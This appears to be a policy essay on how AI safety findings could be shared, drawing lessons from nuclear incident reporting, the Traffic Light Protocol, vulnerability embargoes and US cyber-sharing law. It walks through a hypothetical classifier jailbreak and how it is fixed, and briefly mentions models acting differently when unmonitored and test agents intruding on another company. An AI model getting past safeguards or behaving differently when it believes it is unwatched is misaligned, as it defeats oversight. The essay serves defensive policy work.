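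Governments share lessons from nuclear plant events through the International Reporting System. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs it with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which serves mostly rich countries. National coordinators, usually at the regulator, choose events with lessons for others and submit an analysis of each. Access to the full reports is restricted so that countries will describe mistakes frankly. Every few years, the two agencies publish a summary of the common lessons.

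INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, was designed to tell the public how serious an event is. Level 0 means no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step is roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island is rated 5, while Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident are both rated 7. An event that only weakened a plant's defences, without a release or serious damage, can rate no higher than 3. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would therefore have received a modest rating, even though it was the most valuable warning of its decade.

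Severity ratings are also unreliable early on. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then 5, and didn't raise it to 7 until a month after the accident began. An AI severity scale could help the public compare past incidents, but it would be a poor trigger for urgent warnings.

### How the IAEA protects what its inspectors learn

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. They need plant designs and material records that a government may consider commercially or militarily sensitive. They also have to reassure other governments without showing them these documents.

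The standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to restrict this information to staff who need it for their work. A country can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises so that the agency does not need to keep a copy. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access but lets a country arrange "managed access", for instance by covering equipment that is not relevant to the inspection. The country must still let the agency resolve the question that prompted the inspection.

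Each year the agency's secretariat reports its findings to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, and publishes its overall conclusions. A country can keep much of its evidence confidential, but it can't veto the conclusions. If the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

An AI evaluator could work like the International Atomic Energy Agency, reading model details on the developer's premises and giving member governments only a conclusion with its reasons. The agency's confidentiality is imperfect, as its restricted reports on Iran regularly reach journalists within hours. The main difference is that nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with the records, while an evaluator has no comparable way to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers would therefore have to rely much more on the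 evaluator's judgement. The conclusion should at least state how long the testing took and what access the developer refused.

### Did confidential peer review make plants safer?

US plants performed much better in the decades after INPO's founding. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by around 2000, and average output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because in the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and companies had strong financial reasons to keep plants running. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared plants that changed owners with those that didn't, and found that safety improved after utilities sold reactors to independent power companies. INPO reviewed both groups, so peer review can't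 easily explain that difference.

The best evidence for how peer review works comes from case studies. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO's leaders presented plant grades at a closed meeting of chief executives. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their own plants.

His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is less flattering to INPO, which had criticised the plant privately for years with little effect. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Private criticism was much more effective after the shutdown. INPO sent a scathing letter to the company's board, and top executives soon left.

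Later failures also show the limits of peer review. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nor more than 20 years of peer review had prevented the damage. Fukushima's owner belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Before the 2011 accident, WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant and largely left out whether its design could survive a large tsunami. WANO later widened its reviews and made them more frequent.

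Critics object that the system shields operators from scrutiny by the people who live near the plants. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC to release INPO reports that the agency held. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not customarily publish such material. The court wanted organizations to keep giving the government information voluntarily. But the ruling meant that residents could not see criticism that both the operator and the regulator had read.

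INPO's defenders reply, probably rightly, that reviewers would write blander reports if they expected to see them in a newspaper. That argument supports hiding a reviewer's frank remarks much better than it supports hiding whether a plant fixed a serious problem. In US nuclear power, the public can at least read the NRC's own inspection findings and event reports. If AI companies had confidential peer review, the public would have far less other information to rely on.

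### What carries over to AI

The rule that would transfer most easily to AI is to send a quick first notice and follow it with a full analysis. This rule doesn't depend on anything specific to reactors, and an AI developer can report an agent's unexplained behavior before finding the cause. Near-miss rules for AI need separate treatment. INPO's practice of checking whether recipients acted on a warning would also transfer if developers agreed to be checked.

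Restricted Data is a poor general model for AI safety information. A country that learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb still needed material and factories, whereas someone who learns how to get past an AI safeguard may need only an account. This makes it more urgent to keep such a method secret for a while, but outsiders can also rediscover it by trying variations. A category as broad as "all information about dangerous AI" would cover much university research and public debate, and would be unlikely to contain it. Short restrictions on particular items, as in the grading schemes above, fit the problem better.

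Shared operating experience worked partly because many plants were alike. A lesson about one Babcock & Wilcox reactor applied directly to its sister plants, which ran for decades with much the same equipment. AI developers change their models every few months and don't publish the details, so a fix at one company may be useless at another. Attack methods and mistakes in supervising agents are more promising subjects for sharing, because different models can share those weaknesses.

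Commercial rivalry is a bigger obstacle. In 1979, most US utilities sold electricity in their own territories and bought their reactors from other companies, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers both design and run their models, and they compete for the same customers. In this respect they resemble Babcock & Wilcox, where Dunn's warning stalled, more than the utilities. An AI clearinghouse should therefore accept warnings directly from engineers, evaluators and customers, so that no developer can hold them up.

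AI companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring restrictions on them all, but this interest may be weaker than it was for utilities. Unlike a power company, an AI company could hope to win a competitor's customers after an accident, particularly if the public blamed the competitor's carelessness instead of the technology.

Peer review in the nuclear industry has also been backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. The White House Accord gives no outside body comparable power over an AI company. Even the NRC's position is less secure than it was. Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the agency wants to revise its rules on non-emergency reports and reduce routine reporting. It is also losing experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time employees, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes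 rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A new AI regulator would start without the NRC's experience, so copying INPO's confidentiality would be risky until someone has the power and staff to act when private criticism fails.

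## Deciding who may receive each tier

A US nuclear plant can report a faulty valve to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but no equivalent organization exists for AI safety data, so a developer, evaluator or agency with a finding has to judge each possible recipient itself.

### Seven tests for a recipient

1. Legal mandate: does a law, contract or official instruction give the recipient a reason to have this kind of information, and may the sender lawfully provide it?
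2. Ability to act: what could the recipient stop, repair or decide after reading it?
3. Technical competence: does it have people who understand the subject, and enough time for them to study the item?
4. Security: could it keep the item from a determined thief, including one on its own staff?
5. Independence: can it state an unwelcome conclusion without losing its funding, access or leadership?
6. Conflicts of interest: does it compete with the sender, buy from it, invest in it or have a dispute with it?
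7. Accountability: if it leaks or misuses the item, who would find out, and what would happen to it?

Kolt and colleagues ask much the same of governments, listing security, technical competence, independence and "governance capacity", meaning the resources and legal authority to respond. Academic and civil-society experts need strong security, knowledge of a field where the government is weak, and a habit of looking for ways to abuse a system. Other developers receive information only if they contribute it. This discourages free-riding, but a company can contribute plenty and still have poor security. Kolt and colleagues also neglect accountability. They recognise that recipients might misuse a report, but the sanctions they suggest are for false reporting.

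For the phrasing that got past a classifier in the invented hacking report, the answers differ by recipient. A rival developer understands the phrasing immediately and can check its own model for the same flaw, so it meets the criteria of competence and ability to act. Its conflict of interest matters little here. A government may have legal power over a release and can warn hospitals, though its offices vary greatly in skill and security. An outside evaluator can test whether a repair works but can't order one, and it may depend on the developer for its next contract. A hospital controls its own network and has the most to lose, but it probably can't keep the phrasing secure or use it.

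Failing some of these tests needn't exclude a recipient. The sender can write a simpler version for a recipient that lacks expertise, and can let one with poor security read the material on the sender's premises.

### What AI companies share with each other

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum spent a year defining the agreement's scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum is piloting the agreement among its six member companies.

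Shared information must concern a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) and ways to corrupt training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and a company can share who may be behind them and the route of attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or autonomous action.

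The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety guidance
- monitoring for misuse and intrusions
- finding and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems

These limits let a company receive a competitor's warning without gaining the right to build a product from it. But they would be hard to enforce. Under safe development, a company may generate training data to close a known safety gap, and nobody outside the company could easily tell whether the same data also made its model more useful to customers. The Forum's public descriptions mention no audit of how recipients use the information and no penalty for misuse, although the agreement may contain both.

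The reported results are favourable but vague. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. By May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" across the member firms.

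Neither document gives the number of items the companies shared, whether all six contributed or which flaws anyone fixed as a result. Meserole (2026), the Forum's head, mentioned the private channel in testimony to a House subcommittee in June and referred readers to the February update for details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the exchange is busy or most members only listen. Without naming the companies, the Forum could publish an annual count of items, contributors and fixes, along with the typical time between a warning and a fix. There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it is hard to see how these figures would help an attacker.

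It plans to try the arrangement with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. Both steps would make the lack of figures matter more, because new participants need some basis for deciding whether to trust the channel.

### The US government's testing centre

CAISSI has much deeper access to models than the Forum's members give each other. On 5 May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major US developers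 now take part.

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities. A developer that trusts CAISI with a model is therefore also trusting the other agencies involved, and should ask which of them will see it.

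The centre has the competence for this role but a weaker mandate. Participation is voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing when the agreements were announced. Its duties also give its officials some reason to play down a bad result about an American model. The June 2025 list of duties, reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, includes evaluating security risks, but also resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

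CAISI's independence has since become more doubtful. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

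The Associated Press' November report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously, for its account of the request that staff report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The October account is consistent with this and also relies on unnamed officials, but they were still in government. Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its findings on the safety of AI systems.

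Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both views may be right, because closeness to the president can help an office get things done but make it worse at reporting bad news. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its findings have changed. It is still reasonable to give it hazardous details that few other bodies can test, but its unpublished approval should not settle whether a model is safe.

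The developers signed agreements with a technical centre in the Commerce Department, and the centre's chain of command changed within months. If a recipient gets a new supervisor or starts sharing with another agency, future agreements should let the developer review what it has already handed over and pause further deliveries until the recipient passes the seven tests again.

Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that existing bodies can't handle the most sensitive material, particularly on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where intelligence agencies and companies would exchange classified information. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about dangerous abilities and evidence of foreign targeting, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. In return, they would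 learn what real adversaries are trying to do, which should help them design better tests and filters.

Few company employees could receive the secret part, because security clearance is slow and, under her plan, open only to US citizens. A small cleared group would have to serve everyone else. The centre would write versions at a lower classification for wider circulation, a practice known as using a "tear line". She also notes that a company can break export-control law by passing on weapons-related findings, so staying silent is safer. A legal mandate for the recipient would solve only part of this problem unless the law also protected the sender.

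### What an outside evaluator can conclude

An evaluator needs more information to say that safeguards work than to say that they exist. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about safeguards.

| Disclosure | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of safeguards, the types of incidents the developer tracks, and known vulnerabilities | Which defences the developer says it has, and whether an obvious one is missing |
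| Substantial | The design of filters and monitors, the rules for refusing requests, and measured error rates | Where coverage has gaps, and whether the monitoring seems strong enough for the risk |
| Comprehensive | Direct access to the filters, the data used for safety training (including attack prompts), and internal rules such as who may use the model | Whether the safeguards and the company's own procedures withstand attacks designed against them |

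They combine these levels with access to the model itself. At Access Level 1, the evaluator can question the model, including versions with the safeguards off, and read its answers, but can't look inside it. This allows only basic assurance and might suit a minor update. Level 2 also lets the evaluator retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see how the filters score each request. Level 3 lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. This should give the most accurate results and might suit a model whose release depends on the test. No outside evaluator had tried this much access on a closed commercial model when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

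A contract should name the individual items to be shared, because the tier labels are imprecise. Level 1 is meant to come with minimal information, but for safeguards it includes most of the substantial list, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects outside evaluators to judge whether safeguards are effective. The proposal's substantial and comprehensive lists both include the thresholds at which filters block a request.

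The time testers have also limits what they can conclude. The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, while Charnock and colleagues think testers usually find only obvious weaknesses in three weeks or less, because they can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer that provides thousands of pages but allows only five days will learn little from the evaluation.

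Even a very small disclosure can be useful. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a confirmation can expose a serious discrepancy without revealing any test method, although METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Companies can also share much more, at least with a few well-protected recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and US government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of the design and known weaknesses.

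### Sharing before and during training

All of this assumes that a model exists, but Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that developers start sharing earlier, using information they already need for their own planning. They would share the expected dates of a training run, the computing power it will use, a description of the data, the model's expected abilities and risk level, and the plan for spotting surprises during training. They would also say where the computers are and who owns them, how they protect the site and the model, and who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

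A government can check a developer's early figures against each other using scaling laws, which are observed patterns relating a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it. If a developer reports a very large training run but predicts a model with modest performance, the government can ask why. Early notice also gives evaluators time to reserve staff and cyber agencies time to prepare to defend the site.

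Belfield would make some of this public. The evaluators' names and how long they will have seem safe to publish, since developers usually reveal them later. A developer could publicly state that its security is good enough for its commitments, and give the details only to trusted recipients such as its home government. Belfield gives arguments for and against publishing dates, computing power and data, which competitors could use to estimate costs and release plans, but he doesn't take a side.

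Kolt and colleagues are stricter and would give information about current and future training runs only to governments. That is the better default for dates and computing power, because a government can check the figures against each other without a public list. There is a stronger case for publishing who the evaluators are and how much time they will have. If a developer has booked only four days of outside testing, the public should know before the model is ready, while there is still time to add more.

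Neither proposal settles how often a developer should send updates. A plan filed before training will be out of date if the model develops an unexpected skill halfway through. The developer should tell the original plan's recipients when a forecast proves badly wrong, even if the model hasn't reached a danger threshold.

### Who should get what

The table below applies the seven tests to typical cases. It assumes that each recipient can protect what it gets.

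| Information | Other developers | Government | Outside evaluators | Affected third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | None: they reveal costs and release dates | Full plans: agencies can check forecasts and prepare | Dates and expected abilities: enough to reserve the right staff | None: they have nothing to act on yet |
| Dangerous-capability results | The ability and its severity: they can test their own models for it | Full results: a testing body can check them and other agencies can prepare | Full results: they need them to check the developer's claim | The kind of attack to expect: they can strengthen their defences |
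| Methods for drawing out a dangerous ability | Only what a shared test requires: the rest may help build the ability | Testing body only: it must repeat the test | Full method, on the developer's systems: they can't rerun the test without it | None: the method doesn't help them defend themselves |
| Safeguard design | General approach: details reveal trade secrets and weak spots | Testing body only: it judges whether the safeguards work | The level that matches the claim they are checking | None: they can't change the safeguards |
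| A working jailbreak | Full wording, if their models may share the flaw: they can repair it | Testing body, plus a security agency if criminals are using it | Full wording, for those who test the repair | Signs of the resulting attack: they can watch for it |
| Intelligence about attackers | Methods and network addresses: they can block the same group | Full file to a security agency: it can investigate across companies | Methods without names: they can make tests realistic | Whatever concerns an attack on them: they can block it |
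| Incident records | Cause and failed safeguard, without the victim's name: they can avoid a repeat | Full record to the body with power to respond | Relevant logs: they can check the stated cause | Everything about their own losses: they must repair the damage |

Kolt and colleagues would share more with other developers. For biology, they would give participating developers the evaluation methods as well as the results, including the tools and extra training that testers used. A competitor needs to know that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but it can often test for that ability itself. Sending it the strongest known method adds another place the method could leak from.

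"Government" also includes agencies with very different needs. A biosecurity agency has little use for network addresses, while a cyber agency may be unable to judge a laboratory protocol. Kolt and colleagues would let developers send dangerous findings to some agencies and withhold them from others, which seems wise even when all the agencies are secure.

### Leaks, idle recipients and rivals

A sender can make leaks less likely and easier to trace. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a person needs, records of who opened what, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Evaluators can also test a model through a controlled connection while it stays on the developer's servers. But the sender cannot take back a jailbreak that someone has memorised. Recipients should therefore have to report a suspected leak at once, while the developer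 can still change the filter, even if they don't yet know who was responsible.

Information can also reach a recipient that does nothing with it. The Frontier Model Forum says this can happen because participants receive so much material without context or priorities that they miss the important items, or because nobody has the job of receiving and acting on a given kind of warning. Each recipient should name a person responsible for each category of information and tell the sender what it did, or that it did nothing. If a recipient repeatedly can't use what it gets, the sender should provide a simpler warning or find a body that can act.

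Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because some of the best-informed recipients have several roles. Amazon builds its own models, has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. A report about a flaw in one of those models could help Amazon protect its customers, but Amazon could also use it to negotiate a price or sell a competing product. Amazon's safety team should receive the report under a written purpose limit, and its sales and investment teams should not see it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A scheme could also keep the deposit of a company that breaks the purpose limit.

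Governments can have the same problem as customers. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. In May, two lawsuits were still unresolved while Anthropic was giving another part of the government early access to its models. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman says the government's conduct seemed punitive and arbitrary, and that it damaged trust between the government and the developers.

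She would bar officials from using shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. A complete ban would encourage companies to report, but it would weaken the main reason for telling a government, which is that it can stop something dangerous. A narrower rule could let officials use a report to order an urgent repair or a temporary withdrawal, provided they gave written reasons and allowed a quick appeal, but forbid them to use it in a purchasing decision or an unrelated dispute. For the rule to work, the people who test models would have to be organisationally separate from those who buy them.

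## Labels, sharing groups and coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity

A sender also has to tell the recipient who else may see an item. Cybersecurity specialists do this with coloured labels, which people in rival companies and different governments can understand at a glance. A British government centre introduced the labels in 1999, and FIRST, a worldwide association of incident-response teams, took the lead in standardising them in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*.

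### The Traffic Light Protocol

The current version of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from August 2022, defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The last column of the table shows how each could apply to AI safety data.

| Label | Who may have the information | Possible AI use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting | A working jailbreak on the day a tester finds it |
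| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The same jailbreak, for the engineers repairing the filter |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Signs of an attack, for a security company to use in protecting its customers |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Common mistakes in supervising AI agents |
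| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A summary of a repaired weakness |

The source of the information chooses the label and must make sure recipients understand it. The source can add further restrictions on sharing. Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows.

FIRST defines these terms broadly. An "organisation" can be as broad as all the members of a sharing group, and "clients" are the people or bodies that get cybersecurity services from the recipient. If a tester sends a jailbreak marked AMBER to a large cloud company, the company may forward it to any customer it protects who needs to know. The tester probably wanted AMBER+STRICT. If the sender of a GREEN message doesn't name a community, recipients should assume the community is everyone who works in cybersecurity.

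FIRST says that the protocol is "not a formal classification scheme". It sets no rules for encryption or licensing and is not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) says that the labels are not legally binding, but that US agencies respect them on information that outsiders share voluntarily, unless this conflicts with law or policy. People who ignore a RED label mostly risk being left out of future warnings, rather than the prison sentence they could get for leaking a Secret document. Sharing groups can add their own rules. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy* advises members of the retail-sector group to exchange RED information mostly by speaking, which leaves no file to forward.

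The labels control who sees a warning but specify very little about how recipients may use it, so purpose limits like the Frontier Model Forum's require a separate agreement. The protocol also has no expiry dates or appeals.

### One weakness, from discovery to repair

In the invented hacking report, an odd phrasing got a forbidden request past the classifier in 3 of 50 tries. Suppose an outside evaluator finds the phrasing on a Monday. She phones two engineers at the developer and marks the conversation RED. The wording stays among three people, but the engineers can't show it to the colleagues who maintain the classifier. On Tuesday she changes the label to AMBER+STRICT, and the developer assigns eight people to the repair.

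By Friday she has tried the phrasing on two competing models and found that one has the same flaw. As the source, she can warn that model's developer without breaking the protocol, although her contract with the first developer may require its consent. She also sends the second developer the phrasing, marked AMBER+STRICT. The following week she writes a separate GREEN notice for hospital security teams that describes the attack pattern to watch for but leaves out the phrasing.

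The first developer updates its classifier on day 16. The evaluator tries the original phrasing 500 times without success, but a reworded version gets through in 4 of 500 tries. The first developer needs two more weeks to deal with the variations, and the second developer finishes on day 41. The evaluator then publishes a CLEAR account with the dates, the original success rate and the general kind of weakness. She keeps the exact wording at AMBER+STRICT because it may still work on other models.

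If the developer's own tester had found the phrasing, the developer, as the source, could have left the label at RED and told nobody else. A sharing agreement for AI therefore needs a duty to share certain findings, or at least a review date for every RED label.

### Embargo, fix and publication

The evaluator roughly followed what software companies call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes. On the agreed date the maker releases a patch and both publish an account, usually with a catalogue number that identifies the flaw. When many products share the flaw, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contacts their makers and tries to hold them to one date.

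The embargo needs an end date because a maker could otherwise postpone the repair forever. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not a patch is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the patch arrives in time, the team usually waits 30 days after its release before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. In 2025 the team also began announcing which product is affected and when the deadline falls, about a week after reporting a flaw. AI evaluators could make similar announcements, since they put public pressure on a developer and tell an attacker very little.

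An embargo can hold even among many competitors. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. The flaw would have let attackers send people to false websites. The main software makers prepared their fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public for about a month. The details leaked early, but network operators had 13 days to install the fixes first.

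The embargo on a flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to keep records, was less successful. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintained Log4j. They worked on the fix in public view, as open-source projects usually do, and attack code was circulating by 9 December, before most users could install a fix. The first fix was also incomplete. Gold (2026) recalls in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the flaw left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack.

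### Sector sharing groups

Coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time. US companies share daily warnings within an industry through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which they began to set up in the late 1990s after a presidential directive encouraged them to. A bank that receives a malicious email can send the details to the financial sector's ISAC. Analysts there check the details, remove the bank's name and forward the warning to other banks. The reporting bank gains little from its own report, but it receives many other warnings in return.

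The centres depend on stable funding. MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, relied heavily on federal money until the government ended that support in 2025. Many of its members have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Members with so few staff most need help interpreting warnings and are least able to pay for it.

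Members also worry that a lawyer or regulator might use a frank remark against them. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismantled the council in which infrastructure companies and officials discussed threats. Its replacement lacks the liability protections that industry valued most in the old one, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Executives therefore have less reason to describe their own failures at the new council's meetings.

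### The 2015 Act and its repeated expiry

Congress had dealt with some of these fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that receives much of the information. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and companies that follow its rules get several protections:

- They may monitor their own systems for threats, and other people's systems with permission, even where wiretapping law might otherwise forbid it.
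- Nobody can successfully sue them for that monitoring or for sharing what they find.
- Competitors may exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- Agencies can't release the information under freedom-of-information law, and generally can't use it to regulate a company's lawful activities.
- Companies keep their trade-secret rights in whatever they share.

In return, a company must remove personal details that it knows have nothing to do with the threat.

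The Act protects the sharing of defensive measures and of "cyber threat indicators", such as the network addresses an attacker uses or a method of defeating a security control. A jailbreak that exposes customers' data probably qualifies, but a test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen almost certainly doesn't, so AI reports need their own legal protection.

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, ten years after it began. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest renewal runs to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses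 Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The December deadline still stood on 23 November, when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted that experts consulted by Congress's audit office also want a long-term renewal.

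Industry groups say sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act gives. They may be right, but they also benefit from the immunity. Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the two lapses would be a fair test of the claim.

### CIRCIA's deadlines

A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will make some reports compulsory. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, a company would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It would then have to send updates as it learned more. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

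None of these duties applies yet. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule was still pending on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing incident form.

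Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule would probably cover the large AI developers. But it requires a report only from the organisation whose systems an intruder has harmed. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, such a rule would have required a report from Hugging Face, if it was large enough, but possibly not from OpenAI. AI incident rules need to require a report from the agent's operator as well as its victim.

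### What happened to automated sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service, which began in 2016, was meant to make sharing almost effortless. Participants' computers send it technical signs of an attack, such as a network address used by attackers, and it passes them to the other participants' computers within minutes. The service is free, and the 2015 Act protects those who use it.

Participation still fell, from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared dropped by 93%, according to a September 2024 report by the DHS Inspector General. The report found that an important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving data into the system, and that CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. A 2020 report by the same office had found that few participants contributed anything and that many indicators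 came with too little context to be useful. A defender can't tell from a network address alone who is using it, why, or whether the threat is still active.

The Inspector General's 2025 follow-up found that the volume had risen sharply again by 2024, but that most of it came from a small number of contributors. The total is a poor measure of how well such a service is working, because one large contributor can keep it high even if nobody else takes part.

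CISA got better results with a much less automated method. Researchers and companies tell it about intruders who have entered a network but have not yet locked its files for ransom, and its staff phone or email the victim. CISA says it gave more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. It doesn't know how many of the attacks would have succeeded otherwise, so the count is weak evidence of harm prevented. But each warning went to an organisation that could act on it that day, which was not true of most automated indicators.

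For AI, automated exchange would suit the network addresses of people who try to steal models, and perhaps known jailbreak prompts. A warning that a model behaves strangely when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it needs an explanation and someone to answer questions.

### Flaws that have no patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on the expectation that the embargo will end with a fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can deliver one more easily than most software makers, because it can change a filter for all users at once without waiting for them to install anything. However, the fix may block only one version of the attack, as in the example above. Fixes are much less effective for models that anyone can download than for ordinary software. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working, and people who want to misuse them have no reason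 to update.

A developer can't patch a model's ability the way it can patch a filter. The skill that finds security flaws also helps defenders, and the developer can't easily remove it without making the model worse at programming. The developer can instead delay the release, limit who gets access or monitor what users do. Some AI companies have held back their strongest models so that selected partners could repair their own software first, as Gold reports. Such a delay is useful only until another developer's model can do the same thing. Since the first developer can't know when that will happen, those coordinating the disclosure of a capability should base the length of the embargo on what defenders can finish in a few weeks or months.

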